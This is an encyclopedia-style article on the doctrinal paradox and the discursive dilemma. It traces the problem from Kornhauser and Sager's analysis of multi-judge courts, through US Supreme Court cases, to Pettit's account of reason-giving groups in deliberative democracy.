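# The doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma: from multi-judge courts to democratic theory

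## Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 account of courts with several judges

The doctrinal paradox is a problem that can arise when several people vote on a question whose answer depends on the answers to other questions. A majority can favour one result while the majority answers to the underlying questions imply the opposite, even though every voter has reasoned correctly. Legal scholars studied the problem in appeals courts, where several judges usually decide a case together, and named it in 1993. The philosopher Philip Pettit later extended it to any group that decides by giving reasons, and called it the discursive dilemma.

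In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, both law professors at New York University, imagine a defendant who appeals against a criminal conviction on two grounds. He argues that his confession was coerced, so the jury should not have heard it, and that the jury was selected in a discriminatory way. Either defect is enough to overturn the conviction. Three judges hear the appeal. Judge A accepts the complaint about the confession but rejects the one about jury selection, Judge B does the reverse, and Judge C rejects both.

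| | Coerced confession? | Improper jury selection? | Reverse the conviction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The article's table covers only the two grounds. The right-hand column here adds how each judge would rule alone, given the legal doctrine that either ground is enough for reversal. The two grounds are the premises of the case, and the decision to reverse or affirm is its conclusion.

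The court can count these votes in two ways. Under premise-based voting, which lawyers call issue voting, the judges vote on each ground and doctrine then determines the outcome. The complaints about the confession and the jury each fail by two votes to one, so the conviction stands. Under conclusion-based voting, or outcome voting, each judge decides alone whether to reverse, and the court counts only those conclusions. A and B both vote to reverse, for different reasons, so the defendant wins by two to one, even though the judges' opinions on each ground are the same as before.

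### Preferences and judgments

Kornhauser and Sager arrived at this example while criticizing legal theory. Philosophers of law had long asked how a judge should decide cases, but they had nearly always imagined a judge sitting alone. In practice, only trial judges normally do. Appeals courts sit in panels, which tend to be larger in courts with more authority. This suggests a common belief that more judges make better decisions. Whether that belief is justified depends on what a judge's vote expresses.

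Kornhauser and Sager distinguish judgments from preferences throughout. A person who prefers meat to fish speaks only for herself and is the final authority on her own preference, so someone who prefers fish does not contradict her. But if one of them judges that meat is healthier and the other that fish is, at least one of them is wrong, and the disagreement gives both a reason to reconsider. The same is true when two people multiply 121 by 11 and get different answers.

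Groups vote on both preferences and judgments. Suppose a parent promises three children a treat and lets them choose between a film and miniature golf. The vote is meant to find out what the children want, so combining their votes is preference aggregation. Combining votes is judgment aggregation when, for example, the organisers of a horse race appoint three stewards to rule on whether one jockey improperly cut off another. The organisers treat the three votes as evidence of whether there was a foul, and what the stewards would like to have happened doesn't matter.

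Kornhauser and Sager group courts with the stewards, because it is hard to see why the personal tastes of three or nine judges should settle questions for a whole society. They also argue that most schools of legal thought can accept the comparison. A theorist who thinks the law holds an answer to nearly every case wants judges to find it. A legal realist, who thinks the law leaves judges largely free, may still expect them to look for the outcome that is best for society, which they can do well or badly. Only someone who denies that judges can get anything right has to find another purpose for them, such as reflecting public opinion by accident.

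Even if a judge's starting values are arbitrary, the claim that a certain ruling follows from them is correct or incorrect. Kornhauser and Sager therefore doubt, but do not need to refute, the sceptical view that legal judgments are disguised preferences because they rest on values nobody can prove. The standard of correctness can also be a human invention. For example, people made up the rules of basketball, but a spectator can still be wrong about the score.

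### Why more judges should help

Comparing judges to stewards makes it harder to explain why courts have several judges. The obvious way to learn what three children want is to ask all three, but one good steward might do as well as three. Kornhauser and Sager answer with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It shows that a larger panel is more likely to be right than a smaller one when the question has two possible answers, each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, the judges vote independently, and a simple majority decides.

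If three judges are each independently right with probability 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. Adding judges in pairs brings this probability closer to 1. The judges need not be equally able, provided they are better than chance on average.

The assumption that judges vote independently is the weak point of the argument, since judges on a panel talk to each other before they vote. Discussion can expose a bad argument or raise a good one that a judge had missed. It can also pressure a judge with an unusual view to conform when she is right. Kornhauser and Sager think it reasonable to assume that discussion helps on balance, but they admit that the question is partly empirical and that they have not proved it. Their case for large courts therefore depends on an optimistic view of judges and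 of how they influence one another's opinions.

### Consistency, coherence and the reply to Easterbrook

Getting a case right usually also means fitting it to other cases, and Kornhauser and Sager distinguish two standards for this. Consistency is the absence of contradiction, so a court is inconsistent if it attaches different legal consequences to the same circumstances. Coherence is stricter, because it requires a body of law to follow from a fairly small number of general principles that together make up a recognisable view of social policy.

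Even a single judge may have to choose between following precedent and making the law more coherent. Until 1970, the law in Washington, D.C. treated leases differently from most other contracts. The two sets of rules did not contradict each other, since they covered different situations. Then, in *Javins v. First National Realty*, Judge Skelly Wright held that a landlord implicitly promises a home fit to live in. The ruling made contract law more coherent by bringing leases closer to other contracts, but it departed from the precedents on leases.

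The article's main example of a court with several judges involves three laws that restrict speech. One bans false or misleading advertising, another bans leaflets in public places to reduce litter, and the third bans corporations from taking part in referendum campaigns. Judge A gives commercial speech, including advertising, no protection, and accepts limits on non-commercial speech only if they apply regardless of its content and serve a legitimate purpose. Judge B protects all speech absolutely. Judge C protects the non-commercial speech of human beings absolutely, allows reasonable regulation of commercial speech, and gives corporations no protection.

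| | Advertising ban | Leaflet ban | Referendum ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Uphold | Uphold | Strike down |
| Judge B | Strike down | Strike down | Strike down |
| Judge C | Uphold | Strike down | Uphold |
| Court | Uphold | Strike down | Strike down |

No judge agrees with the court on all three laws, but the court is consistent. If the advertising ban comes back, the same judges will cast the same votes and uphold it again. The court's rule is in effect to permit reasonable regulation of commercial speech and content-neutral regulation of corporations' non-commercial speech, and to strike down other limits. None of the three judges believes in that rule, but lawyers could learn it and predict how the court will decide the next case.

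Kornhauser and Sager use the example against Frank Easterbrook, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, who had argued in 1982 that courts with several members are bound to be inconsistent. Easterbrook relied on a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of modest conditions unless it lets one person dictate the result. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. Suppose that three judges rank three legal rationales from best to worst. The first judge ranks them X, Z, Y, the second Y, X, Z, and the third Z, Y, X. When the judges vote on two rationales at a time, Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z. Easterbrook's view was that a court in this position has no stable rule and that the rationale it settles on is arbitrary.

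Kornhauser and Sager reply that courts do not work like this. Judges can consider every rationale in every case, rather than choosing between X and Y in one case and between Y and Z in the next, and each judge names the outcome she thinks correct. The court only has to pick one alternative, so it does not need a complete ranking. Some of Arrow's conditions are also less appealing when the aim is to find a right answer. If one judge were infallible, it would be sensible to let her decide everything, even though nobody wants one child to dictate the family's treat. Kornhauser and Sager dispute only the theorem's use as a model of what judges do, not the theorem itself.

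This reply succeeds for consistency in their sense, which means reaching the same result whenever the same case returns. It does not address contradictions among a court's answers within one case. In the criminal appeal, the court finds neither a coerced confession nor an improper jury, yet a majority votes to reverse. Later theorists also found that judgments have an impossibility theorem of their own, so courts are not exempt from such theorems just because they combine judgments rather than preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains, Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in 2007 that, for sufficiently connected sets of questions, only a dictatorship satisfies a few mild conditions on combining judgments. Arrow's result for strict rankings follows from theirs.

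Kornhauser and Sager concede that nothing ensures a court's coherence. Each judge's position on free speech may follow from a single set of principles even if the court's combined rule does not. Incoherence is worst when judges stick to their own views and ignore what the court has already decided. Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court did so on the death penalty, which they held to be unconstitutional in all circumstances. A database search in September 1986 found 442 later Supreme Court cases containing their standard sentence of dissent.

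A court can stay coherent if every judge tries to extend its past decisions coherently and they all share an idea of what coherence is. Without that shared idea, trying does not guarantee coherence. In the free-speech example, Judge B may find the law incoherent after the advertising case, Judge A after the leaflet case and Judge C after the referendum case, although each has tried to keep it coherent. This is awkward for any legal theory that welcomes deep disagreement among judges.

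### The verdict on the appeal

The criminal appeal appears only after this, as the second of two short examples of cases with more than two possible results. In the first, one judge would find for the defendant, a second would give the plaintiff one remedy, and a third would give the plaintiff a different remedy, so no result has a majority. If the defendant wins by default, the plaintiff gets nothing. If the court first asks whether the plaintiff should get some remedy, two judges say yes, and the judge who voted no must then say which remedy would be right if the plaintiff were entitled to one. Each procedure is consistent, but they give opposite results.

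Kornhauser and Sager are ambivalent about the appeal. Affirming the conviction seems unfair to them, because A and B would each have reversed it if sitting alone. Both judges think the trial was defective, and their failure to agree on the defect seems a poor reason to keep a man in prison. But voting by issue may promote coherence, because it lets a court develop a body of law on coerced confessions, with a majority behind each ruling, and treat the next defendant with a similar confession in the same way.

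Reversal creates a problem if the case is tried again. Two of the three judges found nothing wrong with the confession, so the prosecution may presumably use it again. Two also found nothing wrong with the jury selection, so the trial court may repeat it. An identical trial would then satisfy a majority on each point, yet the same panel would reverse again.

Accuracy does not settle the choice either. Condorcet's theorem applies to votes on a single question, and the appeal contains three. Suppose that each judge is right about each ground with probability 0.7, independently of her colleagues and of her view on the other ground. If the trial was sound, a judge votes to affirm only when she is right on both grounds, which happens with probability 0.49. A court of three that counts conclusions then affirms with probability 0.485, slightly worse than a coin toss, while a court that counts premises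 affirms with probability 0.615. If the confession was coerced but the jury was sound, counting conclusions gives the correct reversal with probability 0.886, compared with 0.831 for counting premises. Premise-based voting is therefore better at preserving good convictions, while conclusion-based voting is better at overturning bad ones. Kornhauser and Sager similarly point out, in discussing a requirement of four votes out of five to reverse, that a voting rule determines which kind of mistake a court will tend to make.

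Kornhauser and Sager do not pursue the example further. It takes up about one of the 36 pages of *Unpacking the Court*, just before the conclusion, and they remark in a footnote that voting by issue contradicts their description of judging up to that point. The abstract lists three main findings, on the size of courts, consistency and coherence, and does not mention the appeal.

### Earlier sightings

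Others had noticed the pattern long before. In 1837 the French mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson, in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases*, described a jury of twelve trying two men, Pierre and Paul, for theft. Four jurors think both are guilty, three think only Pierre is, and five think only Paul is. The jury therefore convicts Pierre by seven votes to five and Paul by nine to three. It must then decide whether more than one person committed the theft, because that would bring a heavier sentence. Only the four jurors who blame both men can say yes, so the jury convicts both men but finds, by eight votes to four, that no more than one person committed the theft. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Italian legal theorist Roberto Vacca also noted a problem of this structure in 1921. Vacca was a lawyer from Genoa who, according to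 the biographical note *The forgotten Roberto Vacca*, seems never to have held a university post. His paper appeared in Spanish translation in 2013 as *Opiniones individuales y deliberaciones colectivas*.

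## The doctrinal paradox in American courts since 1991

Five years after *Unpacking the Court*, a real criminal appeal raised the problem that Kornhauser and Sager had illustrated with an invented one. In 1985 an Arizona jury convicted Oreste Fulminante of murdering his eleven-year-old stepdaughter, and he was sentenced to death. Fulminante had confessed in a federal prison to Anthony Sarivola, a fellow inmate and paid FBI informant. Sarivola knew that other prisoners were treating Fulminante roughly over a rumour that he had killed a child, and offered him protection in return for the truth. Sarivola's future wife testified that Fulminante later confessed to her too. The Arizona Supreme Court ruled that the prison confession was involuntary and ordered a new trial without it. The state then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to overturn that order.

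In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the nine justices disagreed about whether Fulminante's confession was coerced, whether using a coerced confession can ever be a harmless error, and whether it was harmless at this trial. An error is harmless if the state shows beyond a reasonable doubt that it did not contribute to the conviction. Fulminante was entitled to a new trial if his confession was coerced and the error of using it was not harmless, either because that kind of error can never be harmless or because it was not harmless at this trial.

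| | Coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, on the justice's own view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Souter | No | Yes | No stated view | No |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (5–4) | Yes (5–4) | No (5–3) | No (5–4) |

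The right-hand column shows the outcome that each justice's own answers imply. Five justices' answers supported upholding the conviction, since four saw no coercion and Scalia thought the error harmless. But the court ordered a new trial by five votes to four because Justice Anthony Kennedy voted against his own conclusion. Kennedy wrote that the confession was not coerced, but that his view had not won a majority. To give the Arizona court "a clear mandate" in a death-penalty case, he accepted the finding of coercion. He then agreed with White that a full confession affects a jury too strongly for the error to be harmless.

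The four justices who had wanted a new trial from the start also deferred to a majority. They believed that the use of a coerced confession can never be harmless, so to them the evidence in this case did not matter. They examined it anyway because five colleagues had ruled that it did. Had they not, only Kennedy would have found the error harmful, against three justices who found it harmless. Under premise-based voting, judges must therefore answer questions that their own reasoning makes irrelevant, and Souter did not do so. In *Fifth Amendment*, a commentary on the case, Welch (1992) defended the same three answers as Kennedy and pointed out that they are consistent with one another.

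In *National Mutual v. Tidewater* (1949), a majority upheld a federal statute that let residents of Washington, D.C. bring certain lawsuits in federal court, although majorities rejected each ground for upholding it. One group in the majority wanted to overrule an 1805 precedent, while the other accepted the precedent but thought the statute was valid despite it. The dissenters also accepted the precedent, but agreed with the first group that it made the statute invalid. No justice switched, so the court counted conclusions. In *Fulminante*, Kennedy's vote gave the result of counting premises. The court as a whole did not explain its choice of method in either case.

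### The contract case and the metavote

In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) took up this choice of method and called the problem the doctrinal paradox. Their usual example is a claim for breach of contract, in which the plaintiff wins only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) sets out the example again in a table.

| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
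|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the judges finds a contract and a majority finds a breach, so the defendant is liable under premise-based voting. Only Judge X finds both, so the defendant is not liable under conclusion-based voting. Jonathan Remy Nash, in *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts* (2003), quotes Kornhauser and Sager's two conditions for a paradox in a simple case of this kind. Most of the judges must each reject the plaintiff's claim on at least one issue, but no single issue can have a majority against the plaintiff.

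With three judges and two issues, only the pattern in the table meets both conditions. If every judge answered both questions by tossing a coin, the pattern would appear in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9% of cases. Judges who hear the same arguments about the same law presumably agree more often than they would by chance, so the true figure is probably lower.

Kornhauser and Sager argue that neither method is always better. They object that the result of a paradoxical case can depend on a method nobody deliberately chose, when it ought to depend on the merits. They propose that judges who face a paradox discuss which method suits the case and then take a "metavote" on it. The judges should consider whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences of the outcome are. They should also consider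 the management of their own court and the courts below it.

These considerations can favour different methods in different cases. A dispute between two companies over an unusual contract may matter to nobody else, while a ruling on confessions affects what evidence trial courts across the country admit. In his short explanation in *Fulminante*, Kennedy mentioned both the seriousness of a capital case and the need to give the lower court clear instructions. But he made the choice himself, without a vote by his colleagues.

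### Outcome voting against issue voting

John Rogers, then a law professor at the University of Kentucky, thought that Kennedy should not have had this choice. His article *I Vote This Way Because I'm Wrong* (Rogers 1991) starts from *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas* (1989), a case about a state's liability for pollution cleanup costs. Pennsylvania could be liable only if a federal statute allowed the claim and the Constitution allowed Congress to pass such a statute. Four justices accepted both points and three rejected both. Justice Byron White accepted only the constitutional point, and Justice Antonin Scalia accepted only the statutory one. Five of the nine therefore had reasons to rule for Pennsylvania. But after arguing against the majority's reading of the statute for six pages, White voted in line with it, and his vote made the state liable.

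Rogers objects that White gave no reason for deferring. Scalia could have deferred on the constitutional point in the same way, but he followed his own analysis and dissented. If justices may defer or not as they please, the law depends on an unexplained choice, and the court can no longer claim to decide by reasoning. Rogers also appeals to tradition. *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts* (Rogers 1996) reported that at least one justice could have deferred in this way in more than 150 earlier Supreme Court cases, but that only two justices had done so, both in a single case in 1971.

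The count shows that the practice was rare, but not that the justices were right to avoid it, since they hardly ever discussed the choice. Rogers's first argument also applies more strongly to White, who gave no explanation, than to Kennedy, who gave one. Later events supported the worry that a switched vote makes a weak precedent. In *Seminole Tribe v. Florida* (1996), the Supreme Court overruled *Union Gas* and questioned its value as a precedent, largely because a majority in the earlier case had expressly disagreed with the plurality's rationale.

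Justices switch votes more readily when a case has three possible results and none has a majority. In *Green Tree v. Bazzle* (2003), four justices wanted to send the case back to the lower court, three to reverse its decision and one to uphold it. Justice John Paul Stevens also preferred to uphold it, but he voted to send it back so that the Supreme Court could reach a judgment. H. Ron Davidson writes in *The Mechanics of Judicial Vote Switching* that at least one justice has switched every time the Court has faced such a deadlock. Rogers accepts these switches because the Court would otherwise have no majority for any result. In a doctrinal paradox, a majority already agrees on the result, so this justification does not apply.

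In 1992 David Post and Steven Salop defended the opposite of Rogers's rule. They argued that a judge outvoted on an essential step should accept her colleagues' answer and go on to the next issue. They called the problem the Tidewater paradox, after the 1949 case. In their view, conclusion-based voting gives lower courts too little guidance, makes precedents incoherent and wastes the benefits of deciding together. In *Issues and Outcomes, Guidance, and Indeterminacy* (1996), they added that such voting also makes the law depend on the order in which cases arrive.

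*Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) illustrates the difficulty for lower courts. The case concerned a statute that made a former coal company pay for retired miners' health care. David Cohen's *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (2010) counts four justices who thought the statute unconstitutionally took the company's property and a fifth who thought it violated the separate guarantee of due process. The court therefore struck down the statute by five votes to four, but it rejected the property argument five to four and the due process argument eight to one. A trial judge considering a similar statute would know that the company had won, but could not give a legal reason that a majority had accepted.

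According to Nash, the legal scholar Maxwell Stearns explains conclusion-based voting as the result of a natural evolution in how courts make decisions. This explanation does not by itself justify the practice, but Stearns also rejects proposals to replace it. He agrees with Rogers that premise-based voting opens up a large number of possible paths through a case. In response to the complaint about the order of cases, he argues that the rules of standing, which limit who may bring a lawsuit, tie that order largely to accidents outside the litigants' control. This makes the order harder to exploit, although the law still depends on it.

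### Precedent as an extra issue

Cohen mainly argues that a paradox can arise even in cases that seem to present only one issue, because judges who apply a precedent can also ask whether it was right. In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007), the question was whether taxpayers had standing to challenge the use of general government funds for religious purposes. A 1968 precedent, *Flast v. Cohen*, let taxpayers challenge certain spending by Congress in support of religion, but in *Hein* the executive branch had decided how to spend the money.

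| | Is *Flast* good law? | Does *Flast* cover this case? | May the taxpayers sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alito and two others | Yes | No | No |
| Scalia and Thomas | No | Yes | No |
| Souter and three others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes (7–2) | Yes (6–3) | No (5–4) |

Cohen found eleven such cases in the Supreme Court's history, including *Tidewater*. Earlier scholars had identified roughly twenty paradoxes of all kinds. Rogers counted more than 150 because the count includes cases in which a justice might have changed the result by deferring, including many in which some justices did not state a view on every issue.

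Cohen argues from these cases that premise-based voting does not solve the problem. If the court in *Hein* had treated standing as a single issue, it would have voted five to four against the taxpayers, and that vote would still have contained the contradiction. The court could instead have voted separately on whether *Flast* is good law. But *Flast* rests on earlier decisions, which the justices could also question, and they might have to reconsider a whole area of law to decide one routine case.

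Premise-based voting therefore needs a rule for dividing a case into issues, though in practice the division may not go on for long. Two justices in *Hein* wanted to overrule *Flast*, so a separate vote on whether to overrule it would have had a purpose. A court could limit such votes to precedents that at least one member asks it to overrule.

Cohen's evidence on manipulation also gives some support to premise-based voting. Only two outside groups had asked the court to overrule *Flast*. If Scalia and Thomas had accepted it and kept to their view that it covered the case, the taxpayers would have won six to three. Cohen admits that they might instead have joined Alito if they cared about the result. In seven of the eleven cases, the justices who voted to overrule a precedent did so without the parties directly urging it. Cohen therefore advises lawyers to attack an unfavourable precedent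 even when a majority is certain to keep it, because a single justice who rejects it can decide a case that is otherwise tied four to four. This tactic works only if the court counts votes on the conclusion, because in a separate vote on the precedent the lone justice would lose eight to one.

### Can judges choose the method impartially?

A metavote would avoid committing a court to either rule, but the judges must first know that they face a paradox. Saul Levmore, in *Fractured Majorities and Their Reasons*, recommends that judges disclose any disagreement with the reasoning of colleagues who vote the same way, so that others can see whether a true majority supports a decision. The same disclosure would reveal most paradoxes and show every judge which method leads to which result.

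This knowledge creates a problem for the metavote. In the contract case, Judges Y and Z both think the defendant should win, and conclusion-based voting gives them that result. If all three judges choose the method that produces the outcome they favour, Y and Z will outvote X. The same happens in every paradox with two possible results, because conclusion-based voting always favours the result most judges think right. The metavote can therefore lead to premise-based voting only if at least one judge chooses a method that produces what she considers the wrong result, as Kennedy did. If no judge does this, the metavote gives the same result as Rogers's rule.

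Kornhauser and Sager can reply that judges give judgments rather than express preferences, and that choosing the best method for a case also calls for an honest judgment. Whether judges would choose honestly is an empirical question. Davidson cites theorems about manipulation in voting to argue that every default rule will lead some justices to vote strategically in some situations. But those theorems concern choices among three or more options, and a metavote has only two. With two options and a simple majority, a judge gains nothing by voting for the method she likes less. The danger is that she will like a method because of the result it gives in the case before her.

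Counting only conclusions does not remove strategic behaviour either. Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser's *Bargaining and Strategic Voting on Appellate Courts* models courts that simultaneously decide who wins a case and write a rule for later ones. In the model, judges sometimes vote insincerely on who should win, especially in extreme cases, which makes the court look less divided than it is.

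Nash supports choosing the method to suit the case, but he criticizes the metavote. He thinks it wrongly gives some areas of law special treatment, that its list of considerations will make judges disagree more often about which method to use, and that it offers no way to resolve those disagreements. His proposal treats all areas alike and relies more on clear dividing lines. A rule set in advance also has the advantage that judges adopt it before they know whom it will help.

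Enrique Guerra-Pujol, a reader commenting on CA3blog's *Quality commentary on the panel-voting-paradox case*, argued that a metavote could produce another paradox because it involves two issues, whether to vote on the method at all and which method to adopt. A court can stop the regress by counting how many judges favour each method, but then it is using conclusion-based voting to choose between conclusion-based and premise-based voting.

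The case that prompted the comment, *Hanover 3201 Realty v. Village Supermarkets* (2015), came close to a real metavote. Hanover had agreed to build a supermarket on its land for the Wegmans chain. The owner of a nearby ShopRite repeatedly challenged Hanover's permit applications, and Hanover sued the owner under antitrust law, alleging that it used baseless complaints to keep out a competitor. A trial court dismissed the suit. Three judges of the Third Circuit federal appeals court then had to decide whether Hanover was a proper party to bring an antitrust claim and whether the legal immunity for petitioning the government protected the ShopRite's owner. Post described the decision in *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy.

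| | Does Hanover have standing? | Is the defendant immune? | Who should win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuentes | Yes | No | Hanover |
| Ambro | No | No | Defendant |
| Greenberg | Yes | Yes | Defendant |
| Majority | Yes | No | Defendant |

Judge Thomas Ambro accepted his colleagues' view on standing and voted to let Hanover's suit continue. He argued that published reasons should support the court's judgment, and that a ruling for the defendant would have contradicted the majority view on each issue. Judge Morton Greenberg dissented, replying that judges should vote according to their own view of the whole case, as federal appeals courts had long done, and that two out of three is a majority. In a footnote, Judge Julio Fuentes agreed with Ambro on the method.

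Fuentes and Greenberg each supported the voting method that gave the result he favoured, while Ambro supported one that gave the result he opposed. This does not prove that Fuentes or Greenberg was biased, since there are good arguments for both methods. But the panel again adopted premise-based voting only because one judge was willing to vote against his own conclusion.

As a guideline for later cases, Ambro also proposed premise-based voting when the arguments could have been appealed separately if the rules allowed appeals before a case ends. If the question of standing had reached the court on its own, a majority would have settled it in Hanover's favour, and the judges would have turned to immunity only later. The guideline makes the result the same whether the issues arrive together or one at a time. Post, who had advocated premise-based voting for more than twenty years, suggested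 that the agreement between Ambro and Fuentes might be a binding precedent on how the Third Circuit votes.

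## Pettit's 2001 discursive dilemma and deliberative democracy

In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit (2001) argued that the problem Kornhauser and Sager had found in courts can arise in any group that bases its decisions on reasons. He was writing about deliberative democracy, which holds that democratic decisions should come from public reasoning about the common good, not just from adding up what people want. He thought its supporters had overlooked a choice that their theory requires them to make.

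According to Pettit, supporters of deliberative democracy agree on three requirements. Every member has an equal right to vote, and a decision does not need to be unanimous. Before voting, members ask what would be best for the whole group, so their votes express judgments rather than preferences. They also discuss the question with one another, and anyone can get a hearing and speak without fear.

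All of this concerns how members make up their minds, not how the group should combine their votes. Pettit complains that supporters of deliberative democracy had never said whether the standards of reason apply to each member's views or to the views of the group as a whole. They may have assumed that if all the members reason well, the group will too.

### The workplace vote

Pettit's counterexample is an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious and the safety measure would work.

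| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the employees hold a ballot on the pay rise, they keep it by two votes to one. If a chairperson instead asks for a show of hands on each of the first two questions and derives the third answer from the results, they give it up. With the ballot, the group refuses to pay for the measure even though most members think the danger is serious and most think the measure would work, whereas the show of hands commits the group to a sacrifice that two of the three employees think mistaken.

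In Pettit's terms, a group "collectivises" reason when it ensures that its own positions fit together, not only each member's. Premise-based voting is one way to do this. The employees could also vote on all three questions, notice the conflict, keep the pay rise, and withdraw either their finding that the danger is serious or their finding that the measure would work.

Pettit renamed the "doctrinal paradox" the "discursive dilemma". He preferred "discursive" because "doctrinal" ties the problem to legal doctrine, whereas the employees have only reasons that they discuss. He preferred "dilemma" because he thought the problem is a choice between two options that each have a drawback, and not strictly a paradox.

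The conflict can arise in a group of any size. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List reports that if every combination of answers were equally likely, the two procedures would disagree about 9% of the time in a group of three, and that this share approaches 25% as the group grows. If each member independently has a chance between 50% and 71% of accepting each premise, disagreement becomes almost certain in a large enough group, because most members accept each premise but fewer than half accept both. People who have just discussed a question are unlikely to answer independently, so these figures are a poor guide to how often real groups face the dilemma.

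### Groups that have not agreed on premises

The employees agreed in advance which two questions mattered. A sceptic can object that real groups seldom do this, so they have no shared premises to vote on. Pettit accepts this objection for a whole electorate, but thinks that smaller groups cannot avoid the problem.

Some groups receive their criteria from outside. A promotions committee has rules about what earns a promotion, and trustees must follow the trust's instructions. Other groups look for shared reasons because they want to explain themselves in public, as a political movement does when it writes a programme.

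Still other groups let members support the same decision for different reasons, but their decisions accumulate and begin to constrain one another. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Case for Depoliticising Government*, Pettit gives the example of a party that votes on taxes and spending over the course of a year. Member A wants more money for defence, less for everything else and no tax rise. Member B wants less for defence, more for everything else and no tax rise. Member C wants more for both, and higher taxes. Each plan could balance, but the party votes two to one for more defence spending, for more spending on everything else, and against raising taxes. It must then either let its earlier decisions settle the later ones or go back and change an earlier decision.

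The argument from past decisions applies to almost any group that lasts, but it gives little support to premise-based voting in particular. Nobody in the party has agreed that taxes are a premise and defence a conclusion. If earlier votes bind later ones, the result depends on the order in which questions came up, which was Post and Salop's complaint about courts that count only votes on outcomes. The party needs some way to make its positions consistent, and premise-based voting is only one way to do that.

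### Why a group should answer for its reasons

Pettit's case for collectivising reason comes from republicanism, a political tradition dating back to the Roman republic. This tradition understands freedom as non-domination. A person is free if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in her life, meaning without having to take account of her interests as she sees them. Someone with a kind master is not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

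The state is a problem for this view because it has to tax people, make laws and punish those who break them. Elections and the separation of powers help keep its power from being arbitrary. But an elected majority can still mistreat a minority, and officials, police and judges can impose their own will when they apply the law.

Pettit therefore adds a requirement of contestability. People must be able to find out the reasons for a public decision, to argue that those reasons are unsound or do not support it, and to expect an impartial hearing that can change the decision. This is why he thinks democracy must be deliberative. A decision reached by bargaining between interest groups rests on who had more power, so it offers no reasons for people to challenge.

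Contestability also requires that the body giving the reasons be willing to change course when those reasons are refuted. Pettit calls a person or group that meets this condition "conversable". Suppose the employees vote directly on their pay rise and keep it, and an outsider points out that most of them think the danger serious and the measure effective. They have no reason to reconsider, because their decision did not depend on those majority views. "There is no talking to a group that operates like this," Pettit writes. If they had voted on the premises instead, they would have given up the rise, and the outsider could overturn that decision by proving that the measure would not work.

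Pettit answers the possible objection that courts that count conclusions are an exception, since a critic can read each judge's opinion and challenge the judges one by one. He replies that a group outlasts its members and often has too many of them to question individually. He also argues that a conclusion-based result depends partly on how far the majorities behind the premises overlap, which is not itself a reason for the result. If Employee A had accepted both premises and Employee B neither, each premise would still have passed by two votes to one, but the ballot would have gone the other way.

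Lafont, in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, agrees that contestability favours consistency in the group, but denies that this leaves deliberative democrats with a dilemma. If a decision is democratic because people can challenge it, rather than because it matches most members' views, collectivising reason does not make the group less democratic. This may resolve the conflict in theory, but two employees who lose a pay rise they would have kept under a ballot still have a complaint.

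### The retrial case

Pettit tests his position on an example from Kornhauser and Sager's 1993 article. The example has the same structure as the criminal appeal they had described earlier. A court must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the defendant's confession was forced. Judge A accepts only the complaint about the evidence, Judge B only the one about the confession, and Judge C neither.

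Under premise-based voting, the court denies the retrial, although two of the three judges think the defendant is entitled to one. Pettit agrees that this result is implausible and offers three ways for a group that collectivises reason to avoid it.

The court could treat the implausible result as a sign that it was wrong about a premise. It would then uphold the majority vote for a retrial and revise its finding on the evidence or the confession. This makes the court consistent, but it reverses premise-based voting, because the conclusion now determines a premise. The court must also choose which finding to revise, though no judge has changed her mind about either. Whichever it chooses, it will give a reason that two of its three members reject.

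Alternatively, the judges could vote on the single question of whether there was either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. A and B would say yes, and the defendant would get his retrial. But this question is equivalent to the conclusion, so the court would in effect be voting on the conclusion. Its ruling would also be hard to contest. If the prosecution asked what it had done wrong, a majority of the judges would reject each possible answer.

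Finally, Pettit suggests that the court should worry most about refusing a retrial to someone who deserves one, and should dismiss a ground of appeal only if every judge rejects it. Judge A's vote is then enough to establish the first ground and Judge B's the second, so the retrial follows from the premises. This is still premise-based voting, but without majority rule. If each judge is right about each ground with probability 0.7, as in the calculation for the criminal appeal, the court would refuse a retrial to a defendant with one good ground less than 1% of the time, but it would also order a new trial after about 88% of sound trials.

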